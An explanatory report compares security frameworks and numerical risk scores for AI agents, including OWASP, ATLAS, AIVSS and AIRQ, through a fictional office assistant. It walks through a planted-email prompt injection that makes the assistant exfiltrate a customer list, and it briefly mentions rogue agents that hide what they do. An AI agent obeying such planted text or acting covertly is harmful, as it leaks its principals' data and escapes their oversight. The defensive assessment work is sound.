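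In their chapter on secure code, Gekker and colleagues advise newcomers to favour benchmarks, datasets and evaluation frameworks, because companies with the most capable models may eventually outperform specialised tools. The same reasoning seems to apply to agents. A new filter may be obsolete within a year, but a well-maintained set of realistic tests would still be useful for judging its replacement.

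Some work needs a government's involvement, whoever funds it, because only governments can share classified intelligence about attackers or use it in red-teaming. Public funders were still deciding on their priorities this spring. The US National Science Foundation asked for a two-day meeting in April to identify research priorities for securing AI systems. The programme in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) included one session on agents, one on evaluation and a final one on priorities and strategic investments.

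A public funder could reasonably start with the test platform and simple tools for narrow permissions, since experts with very different interests asked for both. The first tests could cover malicious skills and other outside tools, where criminals are active and there is very little evidence about which defences work. The funder could then fund the cheapest parts of larger projects, such as a complete permission framework or formally verified infrastructure, and expand those projects if the tests showed that these parts reduced losses.

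## What kinds of framework assess a deployed agent?

A company that already runs an office assistant must judge whether the deployment is safe enough without waiting for better research. Several organisations publish frameworks for this, which fall into several kinds. Threat catalogues list what could go wrong, and scoping matrices classify how much an agent may do on its own. Safeguard catalogues list the protections that should be in place, and maturity models rate how well a company runs them. Certification schemes have an outsider check the agent. Scoring systems, such as AIVSS and AIRQ, calculate a numerical risk score.

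### Threat catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a list of ten security risks for AI agents on December 9, 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the entries, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions. An assessor applies the list by checking whether the deployment has the feature that each threat needs.

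| Entry | Threat | Does it apply to the office assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | Yes, any stranger's email can carry instructions |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Yes, it can email the customer list |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent misuses or leaks access it has inherited | Yes, it has all of the employee's access |
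| ASI04 Supply chain | An outside component is compromised | Yes, through any add-on the company installs |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Plain language leads the agent to run harmful code | No, it has no tool for running code |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | False information changes later behaviour | Yes, it can save false bank details |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages mislead other agents | No, it works alone |
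| ASI08 Cascading failures | An error spreads through automated systems | Partly, a warehouse may ship to an address it changed |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | Partly, a colleague may pay an invoice on its word |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent pursues its own course or hides what it does | Possibly, and no attacker is needed |

Eight of the ten threats apply at least partly, but the count is a poor measure of danger. Removing the email tool would make the worst theft much harder, yet the same eight would still apply because the assistant could still misuse its access to customer records. The evidence for the entries also varies. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the threats "are not theoretical risks", but their launch post names a specific incident for only six of the ten.

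*ATLAS* (2026), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is better for following one attack from start to finish. It sorts attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages. To steal the customer list, the attacker might find out which assistant the company uses (Reconnaissance), practise on a copy of it (AI Attack Staging) and get the planted paragraph into the inbox (Initial Access). The assistant then finds the list (Collection) and emails it out (Exfiltration). Beside each stage, the assessor writes which safeguard would stop the attack there. The assistant as first described has no safeguard that would stop it at any stage.

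Mapping several attacks this way can reveal a step they share. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, the assistant whose users could download malicious skills, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Outgoing email is an obvious chokepoint for the office assistant, since attackers who plant text to steal files need a way to get them out, whichever files they target.

ATLAS also labels each technique by the kind of system it affects and by the evidence for it. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest level of evidence, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence. A company with little time can start with techniques labeled both "Agentic AI" and "Realized".

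An assessment should record which version of ATLAS it used. The data described here are from version 2026.07, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. It attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked on the first 14 that focused on agents. Security vendors see many attacks, so their help is valuable, but they also benefit if buyers worry most about the attacks their products stop.

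A third catalogue, MAESTRO, lists what could go wrong at each layer of an agent's architecture. It is probably more useful to a company that builds its own agent than to one that buys a finished assistant and cannot see most of the layers.

### Scoping matrices

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by Amazon's cloud business in November 2025, distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is what an agent has permission to do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person. The matrix has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with a calendar assistant:

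- **Scope 1, no agency:** the assistant finds times when two people are free, and the user books the meeting.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency:** it proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency:** the user asks for a meeting, and the assistant books it without asking again.
- **Scope 4, full agency:** it sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without any request.

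An assessor can place most agents in a scope by asking who starts the task and whether a person approves every change. The office assistant is in Scope 3, because the employee asks it to deal with the mail but nobody approves its actions. If each incoming email started it automatically, it would be in Scope 4. AWS lists controls for each scope in six areas, such as identity and logging. In Scope 3, these include authenticating the agent itself and recording its reasoning. The office assistant fails the first because it uses the employee's account.

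Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, objects that agency and autonomy rise together in AWS's four scopes. A read-only agent that works around the clock therefore has no natural place. Huang, who runs the company DistributedApps.ai, proposes a grid with three kinds of data access and three levels of independence, and multiplies the two:

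risk score = data access (read 1, write 2, both 3) × independence (low 1, medium 2, high 3)

The office assistant scores 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum, because it reads and writes and nobody approves even its riskiest actions. At that score, Huang calls for a comprehensive security programme, oversight by another AI system and continuous validation. AWS puts the same assistant one level below the top of its scale because a person starts each task.

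The multiplication does not always match Huang's own judgement. One of his examples is an agent that constantly scans payments for fraud but cannot block or change them. He considers it less risky than an agent that can write data but needs approval for every change. The formula reverses this order, giving the fraud agent 1 × 3 = 3 and the other agent 2 × 1 = 2.

Neither classification accounts for who can reach the agent. An assistant that reads only colleagues' messages gets the same result as one that reads email from strangers. Huang mentions data sensitivity as a consideration but leaves it out of the score. The matrices are therefore a rough guide to blast radius and give almost no information about exposure. They are still useful for quickly deciding which of fifty agents to examine first.

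### Safeguard catalogues

The most detailed catalogue of security controls for agents is still being planned. NIST maintains a large general catalogue and plans to add "overlays" for AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a general baseline. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents among its planned use cases. The project got its present name on October 20, 2026, but the only outline it offers is for predictive AI.

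A company can already use the guidance that six cyber agencies released on May 1, 2026, a date given by CISA (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a separate edition of it, last modified in September. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners arrange their recommendations by stage, from design and development to deployment and operation, and state who should read each part. They set no pass mark, so an assessor has to turn the recommendations into questions that somebody can answer with evidence. For the office assistant, these might include:

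| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have its own identity in a register of approved agents? | The register, compared with the agents actually running | No |
| Does a person approve actions that would be costly to get wrong? | A blocked attempt to send a file without approval | No |
| Did the company, and not the agent, decide which actions need approval? | The written rule and the software that enforces it | No rule exists |
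| Is the agent unable to change its own logs? | A failed attempt to edit one | Nobody has checked |
| Can the company return the agent to an earlier working version? | A record of a practice run | No |

The guidance lists an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. The office assistant can use only one employee's account, but that account gives it access to far more than it needs to handle email. Using the assistant this way goes against the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whatever the answers to the individual questions.

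The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, is more permissive. It groups safeguards by layer: the model, the controls around it, the scaffolding and the tools. It also sets out who is responsible for each safeguard, which helps a company that buys its assistant rather than building it. For example, the developer trains the model to resist planted instructions, while the company that deploys the agent restricts its access and monitors it.

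The brief uses almost the same email attack as an example. It suggests limits much like those in Meta's Rule of Two, such as narrowing access to the inbox or sending mail only to approved recipients, and advises companies to weigh them against usefulness. Deploying an office assistant that can email only approved recipients could therefore be consistent with the Forum's advice but not the agencies'. The Forum's members sell the models behind agents, so they have a reason to want more uses allowed. The agencies sell no products, but they also lose nothing when a company gives up a useful tool.

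### Maturity models

Steve Wilson's RAISE method rates an agent from 0 (absent) to 5 (exemplary) in six categories. Praxen's *The RAISE Framework* explains how the Praxen scanner applies the method by looking for evidence in prompts, code, test reports and logs. The table gives the office assistant invented but plausible scores, on the assumption that its supplier names its model versions and tracks its software components.

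| Category | Weight | What the scanner looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit your domain | 15% | Tools that match the job, with limits in code | 1 |
| Balance your knowledge base | 15% | Labels and checks on outside content | 0 |
| Implement zero trust | 25% | Checks on inputs, outputs and actions | 0 |
| Manage your supply chain | 15% | Known versions and reviewed components | 3 |
| Build an AI red team | 15% | Attacks on the agent, and changes made as a result | 0 |
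| Monitor continuously | 15% | Detailed logs that somebody uses | 1 |

The overall score is 0.15 × (1 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 1) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. Praxen reports that 2.5 is a common result and that most agents in use score between 1 and 3.

An average can hide a serious gap. If the company raised its supply chain and monitoring scores to 5, the total would more than double, to 1.65. The planted email would still work, though the company might notice the theft sooner. Praxen warns about this and always reports the category scores next to the total. Its example is a system that scores 4.0 overall with a 0 for zero trust. That is impossible under its own weights, because perfect scores in the other five categories add up to only 3.75. Praxen also says zero trust counts double, but a 25% weight is only about 1.7 times a 15% weight. These errors do not affect the advice to read the category scores separately.

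Praxen gives credit only for safeguards it can verify, a rule that would improve any assessment. A planned approval step, for example, scores 0 until it is in use. However, a scanner that finds an approval step in the code cannot detect whether the employee reads the requests.

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, February 2, 2026) rates how much independence an agent has earned, from Intern to Principal. An Intern only reads and reports. A Junior acts after a person approves, a Senior acts and then notifies someone, and a Principal runs its own area and escalates only unusual cases. Promotion from Junior to Senior requires at least four weeks, more than 95% accuracy, a penetration test, no critical incidents, and approval from the technical, security and business sides. The office assistant does a Senior's work but has passed none of these checks, so the company should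 move it back to reading or drafting.

Two of the promotion rules look weak. The framework measures a Junior's performance partly by how often people accept its recommendations, and the 95% threshold is easy to meet if people approve almost everything, as users of Anthropic's coding agent do. The framework also requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. An assistant could therefore start sending email without approval before anyone had tested it with a planted email, unless the penetration testers thought to do so. The specification is free to use, but MassiveScale.AI sells implementation help, training and certification.

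### Certification

In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. According to a consultancy's listing on AWS Marketplace, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, though AIUC revises it every quarter. Auditors review a vendor's controls once a year, and technical tests take place at least quarterly.

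According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the vendor chooses which agents to put forward, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's team looks for gaps and helps the vendor fix them, and the audit typically takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says that an auditor must inspect production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Both firms earn money from the scheme, but the evidence they describe goes well beyond what the other frameworks require.

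The main independent criticism of AIUC-1 concerns who controls the process. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insured agents that failed. This gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but only for agents it insures and losses its policies cover.

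A certificate can also be accurate but of little use to a customer. Suppose the office assistant's vendor earned one for a version that asks for approval before sending email. The company then turns approval off and connects the assistant to every file the employee can open. The certificate is still valid, but nobody has assessed the company's deployment. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results.

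### Where the verdicts differ

| Framework and date | What it assesses | Evidence required | Result for the office assistant | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list, December 2025 | A system's features | The assessor's judgement | 8 of 10 threats apply | Reviewers include staff of technology and security companies |
| ATLAS, version 2026.07 | The path of an attack | Knowledge of the system and known techniques | No safeguard at any stage | Security vendors contribute |
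| AWS matrix, November 2025 | One agent's permissions and independence | A description of the agent | Scope 3 of 4 | AWS sells cloud services |
| Huang's grid, December 2025 | The same | The same | 9 out of 9 | Huang runs an AI company |
| Six agencies' guidance, May 2026 | A deployment throughout its life | None specified | Outside the recommended uses | None |
| Frontier Model Forum brief, June 2026 | Each layer of a system | None specified | Needs narrower access or approved recipients | Members sell AI models |
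| NIST overlays, in preparation | Single agents and groups of agents | Not yet set | None yet | None |
| RAISE, undated | One agent's code, settings and records | Safeguards the scanner can verify | 0.75 out of 5 | Praxen's page promotes Wilson's book |
| Agentic Trust Framework, February 2026 | One agent over time | Performance record, tests and approvals | Not ready to act without approval | MassiveScale.AI sells support |
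| AIUC-1, revised quarterly | An agent the vendor chooses | Audit, code, logs and attacks | The vendor's product could pass | AIUC sells insurance |

The verdicts differ most between AIUC-1 and the six agencies' guidance. The vendor's product could pass AIUC-1, but under the guidance the company should not use the assistant for this work at all. Both verdicts could be right, because AIUC-1 covers the product as the vendor set it up, while the guidance covers what this company does with it. The guidance matters more for the company's decision.

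An improvement also changes the results of some frameworks more than others. Suppose the company limits outgoing email to approved recipients and enforces the list with software outside the model. The assistant stays in Scope 3, still scores 9 on Huang's grid, and faces the same eight threats on OWASP's list. If the change raised the assistant's zero trust score from 0 to 3, its RAISE total would double to 1.5. On an ATLAS map, the assessor could now write a safeguard beside Exfiltration. Threat lists and scoping matrices are therefore good for deciding what to examine, but they show little of a company's progress.

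### What a minimum assessment needs

A small company will not work through ten frameworks, but it can get most of the benefit from five pieces of work. These also produce the evidence that the larger frameworks require.

1. **An inventory.** For each agent, the company records an owner, a purpose, the model version, the tools and add-ons, and whether it keeps a memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing such a register with the agents actually running and denying access to any that are missing from it. This matters because employees may have connected assistants that nobody approved.

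2. **A data-flow map.** The map shows where text enters, what the agent can read, and how data can leave. For the office assistant, text from strangers arrives in files and customer records as well as in email. Data can leave by email, by web request, or through a changed record that another system acts on. Any route from a stranger's text through private data to an exit should be the first one to test.

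3. **A permissions list.** This sets what the agent can do beside what its task needs. The agencies suggest classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily somebody can reverse it. The assessor should try the permissions out, for instance by using the assistant's account to open a payroll file, because a settings page may be wrong or out of date.

4. **Adversarial tests.** Testers plant instructions at each entry point on the map, in a copy of the deployment with the real tools and dummy data. They should adjust their attacks when one fails and count every harmful action, whatever the assistant tells the user. The agencies warn that results can change with small differences in wording, so each attack needs several versions. A few ambiguous but innocent requests, such as the one about deleting two sets of emails, would test for harm without an attacker.

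5. **A trigger for reassessment.** A new tool, data source, permission or model version should prompt a fresh look, and so should any incident. The agencies describe a fictional purchasing agent whose permissions the company reviewed only at launch. Other agents gradually came to rely on it, and an attacker who compromised one of its minor tools could then change contracts and approve payments. The company also needs a fixed date in case nobody notices a change. Three months, the interval between AIUC-1's technical tests, seems reasonable for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

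For the office assistant, the first three items would take little more than a conversation with the employee and the IT department, and they would reveal the route through which the customer list could leak. The tests would then show how often attacks that use this route succeed. The contract with the supplier should require notice of model updates, because without it the company may not know that its test results are out of date.

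## How is a numerical risk score for an agent calculated?

Suppose testers show that a planted email can make the office assistant leak the customer list. A numerical score could help the company decide which of its problems to fix first. AIVSS, from OWASP, rates one flaw at a time, while AIRQ, from the security company Adversa AI, rates a whole product. Both use simple arithmetic, so it is easy to see which inputs determine the result.

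### CVSS, the score for ordinary software flaws

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an assessor answers eleven basic questions about the flaw. Five concern how hard it is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether a user must act first. The other six concern the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in any other systems the attack reaches.

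Experts sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups and gave each group a score, instead of using a short formula. A calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe than the worst in its group. The NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists the usual bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

This base score assumes a reasonable worst case and is the same for every organisation. FIRST recommends that each organisation then adjust it for known attacks and for its own safeguards.

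One weakness of CVSS for scoring hijacking is that it has no field for an attack's success rate. An assessor can record that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, but the entry is the same whether the attack works one time in ten or one time in ten thousand. Much of model developers' progress against planted instructions would therefore hardly affect the base score.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

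OWASP argues that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. Its example is SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but far more dangerous in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore takes the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent.

*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 19. In June, VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* still described it as the project's release, and no later version seems to have appeared.

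The assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives plausible scores for the office assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone on live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 1 |
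| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plain language for looking things up | Plain language drives its actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Complete records | Partial records | Nobody can trace its reasons | 0.5 |
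| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

The factor sum is 6.5. The rest of the calculation is:

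uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to the maximum, because a demonstrated prompt injection is often just text that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

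Suppose the planted-email flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0 and testers have demonstrated it. The gap to 10 is 3.0, so the uplift is 3.0 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 1.89. Without safeguards, the score is 8.9, near the top of the High band.

### Which inputs move the score

The company now requires an employee to approve any email that could do serious harm, restricts the tools to approved recipients and records, and limits the assistant's memory to one session. Autonomy, tools and persistence each fall to 0.5, so the factor sum is 5.0 and the score is 8.5. If the assessor then declares the safeguards strong, the score falls to 5.7.

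| Case | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant as described | 8.9 | High |
| CVSS of 6.0 instead of 7.0 | 8.5 | High |
| Autonomy, tools and persistence cut by half a point each | 8.5 | High |
| Attack only theoretical | 8.0 | High |
| All ten factors at 0 | 7.0 | High |
| Partial safeguards, nothing else changed | 7.4 | High |
| Strong safeguards, nothing else changed | 6.0 | Medium |
| The three cuts and strong safeguards | 5.7 | Medium |

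The mitigation factor affects the score most. Three substantial changes to the assistant lower the score by 0.4 points, while declaring its safeguards "strong" lowers it by 2.9, more than removing all ten agent features would. Strong safeguards reduce the maximum score from 10 to 6.7, so no flaw can rate above Medium, and partial safeguards reduce it to 8.3, so none can rate Critical.

To discourage careless declarations, OWASP requires assessors to assume that safeguards are weak unless there is evidence of better ones. Safeguards count as "strong" only if they work reliably in real conditions and somebody has validated them. But this is much harder to judge than the other factors, because a defence can pass every fixed test and still fail against an attacker who adapts. An assessor could also count the approval step and the recipient list twice, once by lowering the factors and once as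 safeguards.

The figure of 0.67 is provisional. OWASP chose it by consensus, reasoning that no safeguard removes all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It plans to adjust the figure as organisations report results. For now, a rule that blocks an attack completely gets the same one-third reduction as one that only qualifies as strong.

The identity factor can raise the risk score when a deployment becomes safer. The office assistant gets 0, the best mark, because it always uses the employee's account, even though this gives it far more access than it needs. If the company issued a separate, narrow identity for each task, an assessor could reasonably call that limited switching and rate it 0.5. The risk score would then rise from 8.9 (High) to 9.0 (Critical), unless the assessor also lowered another input.

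### Why the published examples all score above 7

Leaving out the mitigation factor and rearranging the formula shows how much depends on the agent. Let k be the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Then:

score = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × k = 10k + CVSS × (1 − k)

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, with a weight of k on the 10. For the office assistant, k is 0.63, so the score is 6.3 plus 0.37 times the CVSS score. Without a declared safeguard, the score cannot fall below 6.3, even for a trivial flaw.

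OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main risks, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. The last column gives the score for the corresponding example in version 0.5.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | 10k | Score in v0.8 | Score in v0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
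| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

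Every example has a factor sum of at least 6.5, so 10k alone contributes at least 6.3 points. The CVSS scores span 7.3 points and all four severity bands, but the final scores span only 2.9 points, with seven examples rated Critical and three rated High.

In the tenth example, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The score of 7.1 is calculated correctly (2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08), but the full point for self-modification is questionable. OWASP gives it because the assistant's goals drift, yet its own definitions require an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point would reduce the score to 6.7, which is in the Medium band.

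OWASP says that when most of a score comes from the uplift, the company should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw, because a patch would barely change the score. This is often good advice, since restricting the agent also limits damage from flaws nobody has found. But the argument about patches depends partly on the formula, which would still give the tenth flaw a score of about 6.3 after a patch made it almost harmless. If a patch removed the flaw completely, there would be nothing to score.

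The uplift hardly changes the order of the flaws in these examples, although OWASP says it can significantly change the order in which a company should fix them. Cascading failures overtake identity impersonation by 0.1 points, and otherwise the order follows CVSS (the two examples tied at 9.4 under CVSS end up 0.1 apart). The uplift would reorder flaws more if the agents differed more, for instance if a company compared a flaw in a simple search assistant with one in an agent that runs its servers.

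### The formula in version 0.5

In version 0.5, OWASP gave the flaw and the agent equal weight:

score = (CVSS + factor sum) / 2 × threat multiplier

With the same inputs as before, the office assistant would score (7.0 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.5. That is lower than its CVSS score of 7.0, even though the assistant has several features that OWASP believes make flaws worse.

The problem is clearer in the supply-chain example, in which an attacker adds malicious code to a library and the code takes over the computer when the agent starts. The CVSS score is 9.3, but OWASP gave the agent a factor sum of 1.0 because its abilities had little to do with the initial attack. The average came to 5.0, so a complete takeover was rated Medium. At the time, OWASP said this correctly moderated a high CVSS score. The newer formula is better here because an unmitigated score can never be lower than the CVSS score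 it starts from.

The examples now score higher because both the formula and its inputs changed. The older version gave goal manipulation a factor sum of 4.0 and a score of 3.0. The newer version uses a factor sum of 6.5, which gives 4.2 under the old formula and 7.1 under the new one. About 1.2 points of the increase therefore come from new judgements about the agent and 2.9 from the new formula. OWASP also replaced one of the ten factors, goal-driven planning, with a natural language factor, and raised the CVSS score of the orchestration example from 8.3 to 9.4. A company that scored its agents under version 0.5 should therefore rescore them before looking for a trend.

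### Why OWASP forbids averaging

OWASP tells assessors not to average the scores of an agent's flaws into one figure for the agent. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank the flaws but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 may represent a very different amount of harm from the step from 9 to 10, so an average has no clear meaning.

An average can also fall as an agent gets worse. Suppose the office assistant has two flaws that score 9.6 and 7.0, for an average of 8.3. If testers find a third flaw that scores 6.4, the average drops to 7.7.

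OWASP advises companies to report each flaw separately and to compare bands instead of decimals. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical and deserve the same priority, but OWASP treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because 7.2 is in the High band. That distinction is hard to defend when half a point on one factor can move a flaw into a different band, as in the goal manipulation example.

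The objection to averaging also applies to AIVSS. Adding the ten factors treats a step from no memory to session memory as equal to a step from human approval to partial autonomy. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, but the formula weights all ten equally. The score is still useful as a rough guide, but its decimal place suggests more precision than the inputs have.

### How AIRQ rates a product

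AIVSS gives the company a list of scored flaws but no score for the assistant as a whole. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Framework* rates a whole agent on three scales. Attack surface (A) is how easily an attacker can compromise the agent, blast radius (B) is how much damage it could then do, and defence controls (D) is how strong its safeguards are.

For attack surface, the assessor scores ten factors from 0 to 4. Each factor then gets a penalty of up to 2 points for published evidence about that particular product, such as a known flaw or a real incident, with a maximum of 5 after the penalty. For blast radius, the assessor scores six factors from 0 to 4 without penalties. The weighted averages become scores out of 10:

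A = 2 × weighted average of the ten factors

B = 2.5 × weighted average of the six factors

Both have a minimum of 1. If an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", A is at least 4.8.

The assessor scores five defences from 0 to 3: input guardrails, isolation, action controls, output guardrails and monitoring. D is the total. A score of 3 requires evidence that outsiders can check, and a vendor's technical documentation can earn at most 2. Action controls get no more than 1 if a user can switch off approval in a single step or permanently exempt some commands from it. This rule is sensible because people readily approve requests.

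The combined score is:

AIRQ = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

According to Adversa AI, a higher AIRQ score is better because it measures how much "risk appetite" an agent supports, meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. A larger attack surface lowers the score if the defences are weaker than this and raises it if they are stronger.

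The table applies this method to the office assistant before and after the three changes. The scores are illustrative, and there are no evidence penalties because the product is fictional.

| Factor | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack surface** | | | |
| User input | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| External data | 14% | 4 | 4 |
| Memory | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 8% | 3 | 3 |
| Planning | 8% | 3 | 3 |
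| Tool execution | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Orchestration | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Communication with other agents | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Output processing | 7% | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| **Blast radius** | | | |
| Code execution | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| File access | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Network access | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| Credentials | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomous action | 15% | 3 | 2 |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 15% | 0 | 0 |

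Before the changes, the only defence is basic logging, so D is 1. Afterwards, the assistant also scores 2 for action controls and 1 for output guardrails, so D is 4. For comparison, the last column below shows the unprotected assistant with a command shell, which raises its tool execution score to 4 and its code execution score to 3.

| | Before | After the three changes | Before, plus a command shell |
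|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface (A) | 5.34 | 4.80 | 5.64 |
| Blast radius (B) | 3.75 | 2.88 | 5.25 |
| Defence controls (D) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AIRQ score | 2.09 | 2.28 | 2.86 |

The three changes make the assistant much safer but barely improve its AIRQ score, because the smaller blast radius lowers the score while the better defences raise it. Giving the unprotected assistant a command shell improves the score more than all three changes do. More capability can raise the score even without matching defences, because the formula only multiplies that capability by a smaller number. Adversa AI, however, says the score penalises capability that lacks matching defences.

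The combined score may be useful to a buyer who wants a powerful agent and is comparing products with similar abilities. A company deciding whether the office assistant is safe should look at A, B and D separately. All three improved after the changes, but the combined score shows little of that improvement.

### AIRQ's results for 100 agents

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) applied the method to 100 agents in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and assistants built into office software. They sorted the agents into four groups, using cutoffs of 5 for attack surface and 7 for defences.

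| Group | Attack surface | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |

The office assistant starts as an Exposed Giant. After the three changes, it becomes a Humble Provider, with an attack surface just below the threshold.

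Coding agents and agents that control a whole computer had the widest attack surfaces and the weakest defences. Work copilots, the class closest to the office assistant, were among the best defended, mainly because they inherit controls from the business software around them. They were weaker at checking what leaves the agent. Their input filters also tended to scan what the user typed but not the documents the agent retrieved, which would let a planted email through.

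Neelou and colleagues emphasise that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended. That figure depends heavily on Adversa AI's trifecta floor, which gives any agent with the trifecta an attack surface score of at least 4.8. Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents, but 49 agents score below 5, the dividing line for the "high attack surface" groups. At least 47 agents must therefore score from 4.8 to just under 5. If the floor were 5.0, at least 31 of the 33 Tight Operators would become Fortified Leaders, and that group's share would rise from 11% to at least 42%.

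Another headline result from Neelou and colleagues is that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but this is partly built into the method. The tool execution factor covers running code, access to files and exposure of credentials, and those three abilities make up half of the blast radius score. A strong relationship between the two is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence of how much damage real attacks cause.

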